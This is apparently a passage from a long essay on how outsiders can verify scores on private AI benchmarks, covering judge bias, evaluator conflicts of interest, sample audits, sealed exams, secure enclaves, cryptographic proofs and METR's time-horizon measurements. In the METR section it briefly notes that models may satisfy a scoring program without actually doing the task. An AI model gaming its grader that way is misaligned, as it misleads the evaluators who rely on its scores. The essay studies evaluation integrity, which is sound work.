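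The table can't show how much of the difference comes from which judge, either. Suppose that an impartial judge would prefer the Claude-trained copy on a share $t$ of the queries, and that GPT-4o and Claude lean towards their own pupils by $g$ and $c$. Then

$$t - g = 0.493, \qquad t + c = 0.609$$

These two equations have three unknowns and fix only the sum $g + c = 0.116$. If the two copies are equally good, Claude is strongly biased and GPT-4o is barely biased. If the Claude-trained copy is better on 60.9% of the queries, Claude is unbiased and all the bias is GPT-4o's. A mixture of these two explanations fits the equations just as well.

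It would help to add a third judge that has no student model in the comparison. It would also help to use queries with answers that a program can check, because many of these judgments may be matters of taste, in which case there is no impartial result to recover. Repeating the training would show whether the result depends on one pair of copies.

The simulation also differs greatly from a real company. One language model has a more uniform style than hundreds of human annotators, so a model trained on its output may be easier for it to recognise. On the other hand, Bansal and Maini chose a mild case in which neither company lets any details of the test into the training data. They say they don't see the effect in the current rankings on SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards. The experiment makes this kind of bias plausible where judges compare free-form answers, but doesn't show how large it is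 in practice. When a program tests code, the risk lies more in the choice of tasks.

Publishing a benchmark's queries and the models' answers wouldn't prevent this bias, but it would let outsiders have other judges rate the same answers, which only the company can do when the leaderboard is private.

### Who pays for the benchmark

An evaluator's financial ties can bias its benchmark. Bansal and Maini point out that Scale AI ranks models from OpenAI and Cohere, which it also lists as customers. This gives it a reason to pick tasks that suit its clients, though Bansal and Maini offer no evidence that it has done so. Truong and colleagues add that the training data Scale AI sells may resemble its test tasks, which would help clients even if nobody intended it. Outsiders can't check for this when both the training data and the test tasks are secret. Bansal and Maini want evaluators to disclose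 their financial ties publicly and to separate evaluation from data sales internally, as financial firms must do with divisions whose interests conflict.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the benchmark's 300 core problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and got it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch AI has since admitted that it should have told them more and promised to disclose such ties from the start.

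The companies also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), an overview of mathematical reasoning in language models. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to it. Even if it did, a ban on training would not stop a developer from using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Withholding the solutions to 50 problems is a better safeguard, because Epoch AI can compare OpenAI's results on those problems with its results on the rest.

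Developers that pay for an evaluation don't always get a favorable result. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI kept the right to publish its findings and reported a score of 2% on Tier 4. It also disclosed that connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems, and that these errors generally counted against the model.

OpenAI's ownership has a more lasting effect on audits. Epoch AI may test any model on the core problems and publish the scores, but it can't share the questions and answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing. An independent mathematician who wanted to check the June corrections would therefore need permission from OpenAI, whose models the benchmark ranks.

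## Checks that leave the tasks secret and what each confirms

In partial verification, an outsider confirms part of a result without making all its materials public. For example, if OpenAI let an independent mathematician check the corrected FrontierMath problems and she found them sound, readers would have her word as well as Epoch AI's, although they still couldn't see the problems. The available methods confirm different parts of a result, and all of them require readers to trust someone.

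### A trusted body runs or repeats the test

NIST has run its face recognition tests on secret images since at least 2006. Vendors submit their algorithms for NIST to run. Truong and colleagues describe several kinds of test, such as comparing two pictures to check that someone is a passport's owner, searching a collection to identify a person, and recognising people in masks. The usual measures are the false match rate, which is how often the software matches pictures of different people, and the false non-match rate, which is how often it fails to match pictures of the same person. NIST also analyses the errors, including whether they are more common for some demographic groups.

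This is good evidence for the score claim, because the vendor took no part in producing the score. The separate tests and error rates also help support the measurement claim, because a vendor can't present a good result on passport photos as skill at searching crowds. But outsiders can't check whether NIST labelled its images correctly, and an airport with bad lighting still needs its own trial.

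NIST can do this because vendors give it their software, something developers of leading language models almost never do. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), no outside evaluator is known to have received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model to protect a benchmark.

Many economists work with tax or company records that they may not publish, so a trusted body sometimes repeats their finished analysis. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (2019), an article in *Science* by Christophe Pérignon and colleagues, describes how the French certification agency cascad handles such papers. A reviewer gets access to the same records through the secure centre that holds them, runs the economists' code and compares the output with the paper. If they match, cascad certifies that it has reproduced the result, on behalf of readers who cannot see the records.

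Such checks are worthwhile because results often fail to match. For *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024), Pérignon and another group of colleagues reran the code of 168 research teams that had answered the same six questions from the same data. Only 52% of more than 1,000 results came out exactly the same. This standard is strict, since even a tiny difference counts as a failure, and the teams had not applied for a certificate. But the teams were professional researchers, and they had overestimated how reproducible their own work was.

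A benchmark owner could arrange the same kind of check by letting one team rerun the test in confidence. This would expose a misreported score or a mistake in setting up the original run. It wouldn't expose errors in the answer key, because the team would use the same key, so somebody would still have to read the tasks to find those.

### An auditor reads a random sample

A benchmark owner that won't show an auditor all its tasks may agree to show some. For example, an auditor might draw 30 tasks at random from a private benchmark of 200, work through them and find them all sound. She would then want to know how many of the other 170 could still be faulty.

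If $F$ of the 200 tasks are faulty, the chance that her sample contains none of them is the number of ways to draw 30 sound tasks divided by the number of ways to draw any 30:

$$P(F) = \frac{\binom{200-F}{30}}{\binom{200}{30}}$$

The chance of a clean sample is 19% with 10 faulty tasks, 5.6% with 17 and 4.6% with 18. At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor rules out any number of faults that would give her a clean sample less than 5% of the time. She can rule out 18 or more faulty tasks, but not 17, which is 8.5% of the benchmark. If the tests in those 17 tasks rejected every correct answer, a model that solves 70% of the sound tasks would score about 64% overall.

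Checking the sample can reveal a bad benchmark much more reliably than it can confirm a good one. If 30% of the tasks were faulty, as OpenAI estimated for the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the chance of drawing a sample with no faulty tasks would be less than one in 40,000, so a few days' reading would be enough to detect the problem.

The number of tasks the auditor reads matters more than the size of the benchmark. Thirty sound tasks out of AutomationBench's 657 would leave about 60 faulty ones possible, or 9%, which is hardly worse than for 200. To rule out more than five faulty tasks in the smaller benchmark, however, she would have to read 78 of them. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, give a simpler formula for large benchmarks. If a share $\alpha$ of the tasks is sound, a sample of $\kappa$ tasks comes out clean with a probability of about

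$$\alpha^{\kappa}$$

If 95% of the tasks are sound, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains no flawed task is about 0.6%. An owner with 200 tasks might not want to reveal half of them for that assurance.

None of this works if the owner chooses the sample. An owner with 170 faulty tasks could show the 30 good ones and pass. Even an honest owner would probably pick its clearest tasks. M-GATE's published grammar examples show what the test is like, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the hidden sentences have faults.

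A dishonest owner could also wait to hear which tasks the auditor wants and fix those before handing them over. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues have the owner first make a cryptographic commitment to every task, which is like handing over 200 locked boxes. The auditor then picks 30 boxes and gets their keys. She can't see into the others, and the owner can't change the contents of any box.

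The owner could still show the auditor a good set of tasks and test the models on a bad one. Rajore and colleagues therefore want the owner to give the model developers the same commitments as the auditor, and to prove at each test that the tasks match those commitments.

Cryptography does not help if the auditor reads a faulty task and misses the fault. If she notices only half of the faults, a clean report on 30 of the 200 tasks is still consistent with about 35 faulty tasks. Finding errors as small as those in FrontierMath requires reviewers who can solve the problems, preferably two working separately.

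A sample audit supports the part of the measurement claim that depends on individual tasks being sound. It supports the score claim only if the auditor also sees how the model did. If the owner also commits to the model's answer and grade on every task, the auditor can regrade the 30 sampled answers. If all 30 grades are right, the same calculation limits wrong grades to 17 in 200. The auditor would still have to trust the owner that the answers came from the model.

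### A sealed test that everyone can read afterwards

Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam, an idea borrowed from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that keeps its tasks secret only until the models have taken it. Anyone who doesn't enter a model may submit tasks. A committee selects the tasks and looks for ambiguities and loopholes in the scoring. Developers learn the rules in advance, such as the answer format and the time limit for each item, but not the types of task. They freeze their models before any task becomes known. The organisers run every model with the same harness, publish the scores, and release the tasks and code a few weeks later.

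After freezing the tasks but before releasing them, an organiser could be tempted to drop one on which a favoured model did badly. To rule this out, Cruz and Aji want organisers to put the tasks and scoring code in an encrypted archive and publish its hash, the same kind of fingerprint that *AgentFairBench* attaches to its test items. The widely used SHA-256 hash is a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows how to construct two different files that produce the same string. When the organisers release the archive, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the organisers must have had exactly this file when they published the hash.

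A matching hash doesn't show that the tasks are good, that nobody leaked them or that the harness used them. An organiser who published the hashes of three archives could later reveal whichever archive suited them best, so each event must have only one published hash. The organiser should also encrypt the archive before hashing it. An answer key to 20 true-or-false questions has only about a million possible versions, and anyone with a laptop could hash them all to find the one that matches.

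How much outsiders can check after the release depends on whether the model's weights are public. If they are, outsiders can run the whole test again, so the score is fully reproducible. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the organisers have to rely on the developer's promise not to change it during the test. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions to catch changes. If a model converts 3/4 to 75% the first time and 0.75% the second, the organisers would report it as inconsistent. Cruz and Aji admit that a developer could still route the questions through hidden tools, and they would rank models run on developers' servers separately as less certain.

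Of the methods that keep the tasks secret during the test, this one gives outsiders the most information, because they can later read every task and judge what it measures instead of relying on a trusted body or an auditor. The drawback is that the owner can use the tasks only once. Cruz and Aji suggest a first event with five to ten types of task and 100 to 500 items of each, which would take four or five months. They note that with so few types, the ranking could depend on which ones the committee chose. Nobody had yet run such an event when they proposed it, so its costs and companies' willingness to take part are guesses.

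### A secret test on a secret model

A private benchmark cannot hide its tasks from a developer who runs the model on their own servers, so either the developer sees the tasks or the tester gets the model. Rajore and colleagues list three common arrangements, each of which requires trusting one party. The tester can trust the developer not to use the tasks, the public can trust the benchmark's owner to run a downloadable model honestly, or both sides can give the model and the tasks to a third party. They also built a system that offers two alternatives, secure hardware and cryptography.

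The hardware is a processor with a protected area called an enclave, which encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain how two parties who distrust each other can use one:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, with which anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
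2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software that it loads, and signs the list.
3. The developer and the tester each compare these hashes with those of the software they have agreed on. Most of it is open source, so they can build it themselves and see whether they get the same hashes.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted tasks.
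5. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall results and shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory.

The developer may not want to show the tester all the code that runs the model. Trask and colleagues let the developer black out parts if a program can confirm that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The tester can hide parts of the scoring code in the same way.

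In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this method in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Its partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the consortium MLCommons, the research institute AVERI and the software organisation OpenMined (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on unpublished prompts from MLCommons' safety benchmark AILuminate and on a secret set from the Singapore institute, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial that OpenMined ran with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and, according to Trask and colleagues, five rows of a dataset.

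The pilot shows that a large developer and an outside tester can agree on such a procedure, which may have been harder than the engineering. The procedure still requires trust. Trask and colleagues say the protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, so the testers' protection depended largely on the chip manufacturers. A tester with more reason to distrust the developer should insist on a different provider.

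The hardware can also have weaknesses. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) mention several known attacks on secure processors and suggest running the same test on processors from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But each extra processor also holds a copy of the tasks and the model, so a flaw in any one processor could expose both.

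Cryptography can remove the need to trust hardware. In secure multi-party computation, the developer's and tester's computers run the model together by exchanging encrypted numbers, and neither side learns the other's data. EzPC, the version that Rajore and colleagues use, assumes that both sides follow the protocol and know the model's architecture, though the weights stay private.

The other cryptographic method is a zero-knowledge proof. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can publish a hash of its secret weights, along with proofs that a model with those weights gave the stated answers. Anyone can check a proof in seconds, but making one is slow, and a language model needs a separate proof for every token, or piece of a word, it generates.

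The costs differ enormously:

| Method | Language model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure graphics processor (Rajore and colleagues) | Llama2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 1% more time than an ordinary run |
| Secure ordinary processor (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor |
| Multi-party computation (Rajore and colleagues) | Llama2-7B | About 230 times as long as an ordinary run |
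| Zero-knowledge proof (South and colleagues) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token |

For 5,153 short questions, multi-party computation with Llama2-7B would take nearly 18 hours, compared with under five minutes in the secure graphics processor. The two computers would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes, or 39 per question. These figures are extrapolated from ten timed samples of 100 tokens each. An agent that writes thousands of tokens per task would need far more time and data transfer. Zero-knowledge proofs have become faster since the nanoGPT experiment. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports generating a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, but this is still far too slow for a long test.

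Schnabl and colleagues' method costs about 48 times as much as using an ordinary graphics processor. The 21.7 times in their summary compares ordinary processors with graphics processors and leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. The compressed model scored only 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though the two were also tested with different context sizes. A signed score for a compressed model is therefore only a rough guide to the original. Secure graphics processors avoid most of this overhead. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for the one in their pilot.

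The largest models are harder to run in an enclave because they need several graphics processors at once. The pilot used machines with one each, and Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for several as a limitation in 2025. Agent tasks set in a simulated office, like AutomationBench's, could probably run inside an enclave, but tasks that require the open internet can't, because the arrangement depends on nothing leaving the enclave.

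Where these methods work, they strongly support the claimed score and can also show that customers get the model that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave sign each answer to a customer together with the model's hash and test result. South and colleagues let a customer challenge the developer to prove that a suspicious answer came from the tested weights. If the developer could quietly serve a cheaper model instead, testing would not help a company predict how well the model it receives will handle its invoices.

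An enclave does much less to support the measurement claim. If an answer key is wrong, the enclave will sign the wrong score. Rajore and colleagues point out that an enclave can run a quality check on every task and report to the auditor only whether the benchmark passed. But this works only for checks that a program can perform. A program could count duplicate questions, but deciding whether a question is ambiguous usually takes a person. Releasing only the overall results also makes faults harder to find. OpenAI found many of the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could examine tasks that a strong model kept failing.

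South and colleagues used public questions in their experiments, but they also consider private ones. They admit that a proof that a secret model scored 80% on a secret test would contain no information by itself. The proof becomes useful if the owner publishes a hash of the test and two models are tested on it, or if an auditor vouches for the test matching that hash. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both developers and data owners. If NIST also examined the tasks, readers would have its judgment of the tasks as well as a signed score.

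### Logs, result files and what evaluators disclose

Another check takes much less work because it uses files that already exist. Hicsonmez and colleagues want conference reviewers to compare a paper's numbers with the logs of its experiments, and then to run the scoring code on the model's saved answers. Five experienced reviewers tried the second step. A short script took them about 5 minutes on average and a longer one between 45 minutes and an hour, far less than it takes to review a paper. The conference would then mark the results as consistent, inconclusive or inconsistent with the files.

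This catches honest mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number copied from the wrong row. It offers little protection against dishonesty, because authors can forge the files, as Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge. The logs also don't show whether a model had seen the test data. A stronger check would have an independent server run the authors' code and models, but Hicsonmez and colleagues think this would be too expensive for the near future. The double-blind pilot did something similar for one model, with backing from several organisations.

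Benchmark owners could use a version of this check without showing anyone a task. Artificial Analysis could publish each model's score on each of the 657 AutomationBench tasks, identified only by a number. Outsiders could then recompute the averages. They could also test Astra's 1.8-point lead over Grok 4.6 properly. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two models' scores on task $i$, the standard error of the lead is

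$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the } d_i}{\sqrt{657}}$$

If that standard deviation were 0.25, the standard error would be 1 point and the lead would be nearly twice as large. If it were 0.5, the standard error would be 2 points, which is more than the lead. Outsiders can't tell from the two averages alone which value is closer to the truth. The numbering should be random, because otherwise a developer that had logged the tasks could learn which of its answers were wrong.

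Government advice to evaluators asks for more than numbers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the federal department ISED, has published such advice as part of an international series. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks every evaluator to disclose at least:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent
- the method, including how the evaluator computes the score and, if a model does the grading, which version and prompt
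- the version and settings of the tested model
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any relationship with the model's developer

The advice on uncertainty gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 right answers may be no better. Many leaderboards would look less decisive if they printed such intervals. But the interval only accounts for chance in which questions were on the test, so a test with a faulty answer key can still have a very narrow interval.

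ISED recommends openness by default, with three exceptions: dangerous information, methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, and test questions that might end up in training data. If evaluators can't publish a dataset, they should explain how they made and validated it, and perhaps add invented examples. The advice also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need detailed findings to fix a model. Sharing those findings with developers is a problem for a private benchmark, because the more a developer learns about the tasks its model failed, the less informative its next score on those tasks will be.

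The institute also recommends holding back a large part of any test, because developers can generate training data that resembles whatever is public. It wants impartial third parties to keep the held-out part. This would help because, under the institute's other recommendations, the evaluator supplies all the information. A reader who knows the purpose, method and settings can judge whether a test measures what it should, but has to trust that the evaluator did what it describes.

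### What only new tasks can show

Most of these checks examine a score on one set of tasks. If a developer published only the best score from 27 equally good variants, or its model had trained on leaked copies of the tasks, an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof would confirm the inflated score, just as a rerun would. An outside team that wrote 400 new tasks to test the same ability would probably get a score close to the true one, with a standard error of at most 2.5 points, and wouldn't need the benchmark owner's permission.

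Replication can't confirm that the original score was correctly reported, and the owner can object that the new tasks are different. An auditor who has drawn 30 of the secret tasks for a partial check could test that objection by having office workers rate their difficulty against that of the new ones, a comparison that otherwise only the owner can make. If the workers rate the two sets as similarly difficult, the objection is much weaker. Only a few people who signed a confidentiality agreement would have seen the secret tasks.

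A sealed exam also uses new tasks, but its organisers choose them, so a second team would still have to test whether other tasks for the same abilities give the same result. Even a matching result would be only indirect evidence about performance in real work. The table compares replication with the partial checks.

| Method | Score claim | Measurement claim | Extrapolation claim | Whom readers must trust |
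|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted body runs the test | Confirms it | Helps, if the body analyses the errors | Little | The body |
| Trusted body repeats the analysis | Confirms it | No | No | The body, and the owner for the tasks |
| Auditor reads a random sample | No, unless she also sees the model's results | Limits the number of faulty tasks | No | The auditor, and the owner if it made no commitments |
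| Sealed exam with later release | Anyone can check it if the weights are public | Anyone can read the tasks afterwards | Little | The organisers until the release, and the developer if the weights are secret |
| Secure hardware | Confirms it | Only what a program can check | Can show that customers get the tested model | The chip manufacturer and cloud provider, and the owner for the tasks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Confirms it | Only what a program can check | Can show that customers get the tested model | The proof software, and the owner for the tasks |
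| Logs and scoring code | Catches honest mistakes | No | No | Whoever supplied the files |
| Disclosure by the evaluator | No | Lets readers judge the method | Shows what use the test is meant for | The evaluator |
| Replication with new tasks | No | Tests whether the result holds beyond the original tasks | Some evidence, if the new tasks come from real work | The new team, though others can repeat its work if it publishes the tasks |

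## Public and private tasks in METR's measurements of research ability

Claims that AI systems will soon automate AI research often rest on one chart from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR tests leading AI models on software and research tasks and plots how long a task each model can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete for the highest figure, and Wall Street investors search the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or ending. METR accepts free computing credits from AI companies but no money.

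Most of METR's tasks are private, but METR publishes its analysis code, models' results on each task, and data about the tasks, such as how long they take people. METR's experience is therefore a good guide to what outsiders would gain if Artificial Analysis published its AutomationBench results task by task.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

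Version 1.1 of the suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from a minute to more than 20 hours. The last five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Most experts can make progress on these problems if they have eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

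METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task length is four hours. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. Most of the hardest tasks have estimated lengths. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

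The model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff also review suspicious runs in which the model may have satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the length of a task in human time, the model's predicted chance of success is

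$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ and $\beta$ are the values that best fit the model's passes and fails. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks count for less in the fit, so a family of 16 has the weight of four unrelated tasks.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures imply that $h$ is about 12 hours and $\beta$ about 0.6. The curve gives the model an 80% chance of completing a 70-minute task, 56% for an eight-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the pass rate moves the horizon by hours.

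A model's time horizon can even fall when its record improves. In an analysis from March 2026, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to account for a few failures on easy tasks.

### The effect of dropping the public tasks

The problems and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks (15%): 1 of the 66 short tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all 5 RE-Bench tasks. The public listings include a request that developers not train on these tasks.

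In the same analysis, METR recomputed the horizons without these 34 tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by at most 5–10% in either direction. This is mildly reassuring about contamination, as the frontier models' results on GSM1k were, but the test is not sensitive because 85% of the tasks stay the same. Comparing each model's pass rates on public and private tasks of similar length would be a more sensitive test. The 80% horizons changed more, and for many recent models they fell.

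Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop of 40%. To find out why, METR listed the public tasks on which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had not already succeeded every time:

| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research: "which does worse" | HCAST | 0 | 0 |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0 | 83 |
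| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model | RE-Bench | 0 | 100 |
| Solving programming-contest problems in Rust | RE-Bench | 25 | 100 |
| Small scaling-law experiment | RE-Bench | 25 | 86 |
| Repairing a model's embedding | RE-Bench | 50 | 100 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on RE-Bench. (The fifth RE-Bench task is missing because Opus 4.5 already passed it every time.)

It may seem odd that so few tasks could be worth almost five hours, but the flat curve explains it. From METR's figures for the private tasks, $\beta$ is about 0.65, which puts the predicted success rate on an eight-hour task at 48%, compared with 56% on the full suite. A difference of 8 points is enough to produce the whole drop. Five tasks can easily cause that. Suppose that a model passes half of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, including all five from RE-Bench. Without those five, its pass rate on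 the rest is

$$\frac{15.5 - 5}{26} \approx 40\%$$

or 10 points lower.

### Why Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on RE-Bench

The obvious suspicion is contamination. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's answer, and simple checks can miss a model that has learned from a reworded solution. Still, the timing is some evidence against a leak. The RE-Bench tasks were already public by May 2025, about half a year before Opus 4.5 came out, and that model failed one of them on every attempt. If Anthropic had accidentally collected the solutions from the web, Opus 4.5 would probably have benefited too, though the newer training set could contain copies that the older one lacked.

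Opus 4.6 may also just be good at this kind of work. RE-Bench tasks are optimisation problems, in which the model repeatedly tries to improve a measurable result. METR notes that Opus 4.6 did particularly well on similar AI research tasks in Anthropic's model card. Anthropic reported those results about its own model, but memorising RE-Bench wouldn't explain them because the tasks were different.

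METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects the noise in a result that depends on a handful of tasks. Opus 4.6 passed three of the RE-Bench tasks every time, so the noise comes from which long tasks the suite contains rather than from luck on the model's attempts. If the suite had five more cybersecurity tasks and no RE-Bench, the same model would have a different horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Both figures fall well within that range.

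Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true value. Many of the tasks rated longest were probably overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks. METR warns readers not to rely on these numbers, because the correction extrapolates from the effect of adding more noise.

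I think the most likely explanation is real strength at optimisation combined with a shortage of long tasks. The shortage matters because a skill that matters for five tasks has a large effect on the horizon only if there are few other long tasks. But nothing METR has published rules out contamination.

New private tasks could show whether contamination explains Opus 4.6's RE-Bench scores. If METR wrote 20 optimisation problems as long as those in RE-Bench and Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of them, contamination would no longer be needed to explain the scores. If it passed only a quarter, contamination would be the best explanation, provided that people found the new problems as hard as the old ones. To measure the noise, METR would need many more long tasks of other kinds, rather than more runs of the existing ones.

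Outsiders could do some of this work because the disputed tasks are the public ones. Anyone with the computing power can change the details of a RE-Bench problem so that the published solution fails, then see whether the model still succeeds. They can also read the record of a run to see whether the model reached its solution by trial and error or wrote it immediately. If the jump had come from five private tasks, only METR could have run these checks.

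Dropping the public tasks lowers the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but it also removes every RE-Bench problem, the part of the suite closest to AI research. The remaining tasks are mostly general software, machine-learning and cybersecurity work. The two horizons therefore measure somewhat different abilities, as do the scores on SWE-bench Pro's public and commercial tasks, and the gap between them can't be attributed to contamination alone. The private-only figure avoids doubts about public tasks, but it excludes the evidence most relevant to AI research automation.

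### What outsiders learned from the published data

In May 2025, abstractapplic, who had written one of the HCAST tasks, reproduced METR's main result from its public data, then refitted the trend using only the HCAST tasks that METR labelled fully private (*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*). On the long-run trend for all tasks, models would complete month-long tasks before 2030. Using only the private tasks moved that date to mid-2039.

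Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, replied that the filter had also removed the very short tasks, which are private too. The oldest models can pass only those tasks, so without them these models have no time horizon and the trend covers two years instead of six. abstractapplic put the short tasks back, got a projected date of mid-2030, about half a year later than with all tasks, and corrected the post.

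Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, worked out how little the contributor's first filter had left. Only 32 of the 170 tasks then in the suite remained, which widens the error bars by a factor of $\sqrt{170/32}$, and the shorter period makes the slope about three times as uncertain. Together that gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{170}{32}} \times 3 \approx 6.9$$

times the original error. When Kwa ran a similar analysis himself, the 80% interval for month-long tasks stretched from early 2026 to mid-2047. The private HCAST tasks were too few to confirm METR's forecast or to refute it.

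This exchange went better than the imagined dispute over AutomationBench, in which the owner answers every contrary result with "your tasks are different". Both sides had the same data, so METR could identify the exact step that had gone wrong, and the critic could rerun the analysis to check METR's reply.

The exchange also showed that some tasks are only partly private. Of the 91 tasks in Kwa's breakdown by privacy, METR believed that 32 were fully private, 22 had only the problem online, and 35 had both the problem and the solution online. METR's later figure of 15% counts tasks with both problem and solution public, so it may leave out tasks like those 22. Even the "fully private" label depends on trusting contributors. abstractapplic points out that a contributor could have reused a task's ideas elsewhere, or posted a solution, without METR finding out. To guard against leaks during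 testing, METR requires services that run models on its private tasks not to retain the tasks.

The contributor had more specific doubts about the human times. METR's dataset lists the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Contributors had to recruit their own testers, and both contributor and tester earned more if the tester reported more hours. Yet when abstractapplic removed every task with an estimated time, the forecast hardly changed.

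Another critic counted only 14 tasks on METR's list with human times between about one hour and about four, the range through which the best models' horizons rose during 2025. METR had also published short descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and many of those in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer that wanted a longer horizon could have trained its model on similar problems without seeing any private tasks. A main author of the original paper, writing for METR, has since conceded that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem, and that the data can't support some analyses of subsets.

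*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. It reanalyses results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. A model can therefore get from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a substantial criticism of the measurement claim, and Fithian did not need access to the tasks to make it.

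METR's trend has proved more robust than its individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time, which is how long horizons take to double, by as much as 10%. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis counted failed human attempts as evidence that a task was long. Kinniment had given a similar ranking the year before, saying METR was most confident that an exponential trend exists, less confident in the precise doubling time and least confident in the exact horizons.

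The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR enlarged the suite, its estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. An outsider who reanalyses one fixed set of tasks won't detect this sensitivity.

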